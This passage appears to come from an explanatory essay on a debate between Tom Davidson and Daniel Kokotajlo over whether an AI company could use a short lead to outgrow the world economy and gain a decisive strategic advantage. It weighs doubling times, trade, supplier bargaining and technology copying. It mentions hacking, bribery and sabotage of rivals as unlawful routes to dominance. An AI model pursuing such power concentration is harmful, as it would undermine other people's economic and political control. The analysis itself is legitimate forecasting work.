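With one-year doublings (g = 0.69), adding $1 trillion every year would shorten the company's wait from 8.6 years to 7.4.

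The company might not need to match all $400 trillion of the world's capital. Much of that capital is houses, shops and hospitals, which cannot be used to build factories, and its owners would not devote all of the rest to growth. If the company had to match only a quarter, it would need $100 trillion, which it could reach in 6.6 years if it doubled every year. That is only two years sooner than it would reach $400 trillion, because each halving of the target saves one doubling.

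Even if the company owned most of the world's capital, it might not be able to control everyone else. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson that the US economy is 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the US cannot dominate Russia, because Russia has nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this. He replied that whoever had such a large economic lead would probably also develop technology that could disable those weapons, and could control most resources in space.

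### Why Davidson changed his mind

Davidson later added a note saying he now found the scenario more plausible. A reader had asked in the comments on Forethought's note why he used the doubling time from just after AI could do all cognitive work, even though AI would keep improving rapidly during the lead.

He originally argued that once rivals caught up in AI, they would pull ahead by learning more from production. They would still own more physical capital than the company, so in their next doubling they would build more machines than it had ever built. On reflection, he thought this argument relied too heavily on the number of machines built. A company with much smarter AI might learn more from each machine. It would also go through many short generations of machines, each improving on the last, while everyone else built a similar number of machines all at once.

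He decided that the calculation should start later, when the software intelligence explosion is nearing its end. By then the company would have far better AI and would have spent more time experimenting with robots, so its capital might multiply much faster. Rivals would get equally good AI soon afterward, so the company would have to overtake them quickly.

Davidson also made some of his assumptions less favorable to the company. He thought that in the most plausible version, the company had a lead of about six months, about $250 billion of physical capital, and a doubling time that started at one month and then shortened. If the doubling time stayed at one month, $250 billion would grow to only $16 trillion in six months. If the growth rate doubled with every five doublings of capital, the capital would reach $400 trillion in about five and a half months. The company would therefore need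 to grow extremely fast from the start and then accelerate further. Davidson said he would still bet against the company, though less confidently than before.

There is some support for faster doublings. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if building factories were not a bottleneck, the number of robots could double within months, funded by the robots' own earnings, and that outside investment would speed this up. It also notes that duckweed can double its mass in under 48 hours, so physics allows complicated systems to copy themselves quickly, but this doesn't show how soon anyone could build an industrial equivalent. Binder cites doubling times of 10 to 16 months for established kinds of robots, about ten times slower than the company would need.

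*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. Progress in each area speeds up the others, and growth becomes infinite within six years. This makes rapid growth across the whole economy more believable, but six years is far longer than the six-to-nine-month lead the company would have.

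### Could it get there by trading?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who cowrote *AI 2027*, replied to Davidson that the company could outgrow the rest of the world by trading with it. The company would sell products that need little physical capital, such as software, drugs, films and consulting, and use the income to buy raw materials and hire people for physical work. It would use these to build a robot economy that it kept for itself. Once that economy could supply all its own needs, the company would no longer need money from anyone else.

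This fits the first year of the monopoly case quite well. A company with $0.56 trillion of annualized revenue and a 45% margin would earn about $250 billion a year, which matches the value of the physical capital in Davidson's revised scenario. So the company could plausibly pay for the start of the new industry through trade, without breaking the law. Whether it then outgrew the world would depend on how fast that industry could reproduce itself.

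Kokotajlo thinks growth could be extremely fast. He gives a probability of between 5% and 50% that AIs would develop tiny self-copying machines in under three months, after running experiments in perhaps thousands of rented laboratories. Davidson agreed that the probability is above 5%. Neither offered a calculation for such machines, so the figure mostly reflects their uncertainty.

Davidson's main doubt about the trade route is that sellers can bargain. ASML, which makes machines the company would need, could wait six months and deal with a rival instead. Suppose ASML's help is worth $100 billion to the company now, and a rival would pay $60 billion for it later. ASML would then have little reason to accept much less than $60 billion, which leaves the company $40 billion at most. Many other suppliers in the chip industry also have few competitors, and each could demand a share in the same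 way.

Kokotajlo replied that the company could buy ASML or pay ASML's suppliers to work for the company instead. He also suggested hacking and bribery, which are crimes. Davidson expected hacking to fail because ASML keeps secrets on computers with no internet connection and in its employees' heads. Going to the suppliers would delay the company by many months, since ASML's factories contain years of the suppliers' output. He thought Kokotajlo's best argument was that the company might sabotage its rivals for years, leaving ASML with nobody else to wait for. Growth that depended on such sabotage would no longer be lawful.

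Governments would also take a share. If the company built its robots in Germany, Germany could tax the profits. Much of the world's industrial workforce and equipment is outside the company's home country, so the company could not avoid these taxes without giving up most of the factories it needed.

Davidson argues that a country with a quarter of world output cannot outgrow the rest by refusing to trade if the others keep trading among themselves. He expects countries that do trade to split the gains in a way that keeps their shares of the world economy about the same. The US has traded for a century without coming to produce most of the world's output. A company with less than 1% of world output would be in an even weaker position if it refused to trade. To outgrow everyone else through trade, it would need much more than a proportional share of the gains in deal after deal.

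### How fast would its technology spread?

Trade also lets other people copy the company. They can take apart a robot they have bought, or use the methods AI developers already use to copy one another. Followers can copy what works instead of making every discovery themselves, as the leader must. Davidson considers this the most convincing reason to doubt that a country could outgrow the world.

A company could control sales of its technology better than a country could. American businesses compete with one another to sell new technology abroad, and the government would have to stop them one by one. A single company could refuse any sale that helped others catch up. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* similarly argues that spies and imitators in the Industrial Revolution had decades and a whole economy to steal from, whereas one company could hoard its ideas for a few months or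 years. ("DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world.) But hoarding costs money, and a company that sells too little may lose to a rival that sells more. Growing through trade makes this trade-off harder, because it requires large sales from the start.

Kokotajlo argues that copying would be too slow to matter, an argument that goes back to his *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). Suppose the company's AIs make progress 100 times as fast as people do. If human engineers need six months to take apart a new product and build their own version, the company will have made 50 years' worth of progress by the time they finish, and their copy will be obsolete.

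Davidson replied that the engineers would have AI too, which should speed up copying as much as invention. They then disagreed about how good that AI would be. Davidson estimated that a six-month lead during a software intelligence explosion might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. He conceded that German companies using AI from six months earlier might then be too slow to catch up.

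But such a gap would not last once software progress slowed. Other companies would then get equally good AI, and they could copy the leader's machines if the industrial expansion still had years to run. Kokotajlo expects the two explosions to overlap, so that the leader has most of the capital that matters before anyone catches up. If the leader's physical capital doubled every year, though, $250 billion would grow to only about $350 billion during a six-month lead. Rivals would then have about ten years to copy the leader's methods before it could reach $400 trillion.
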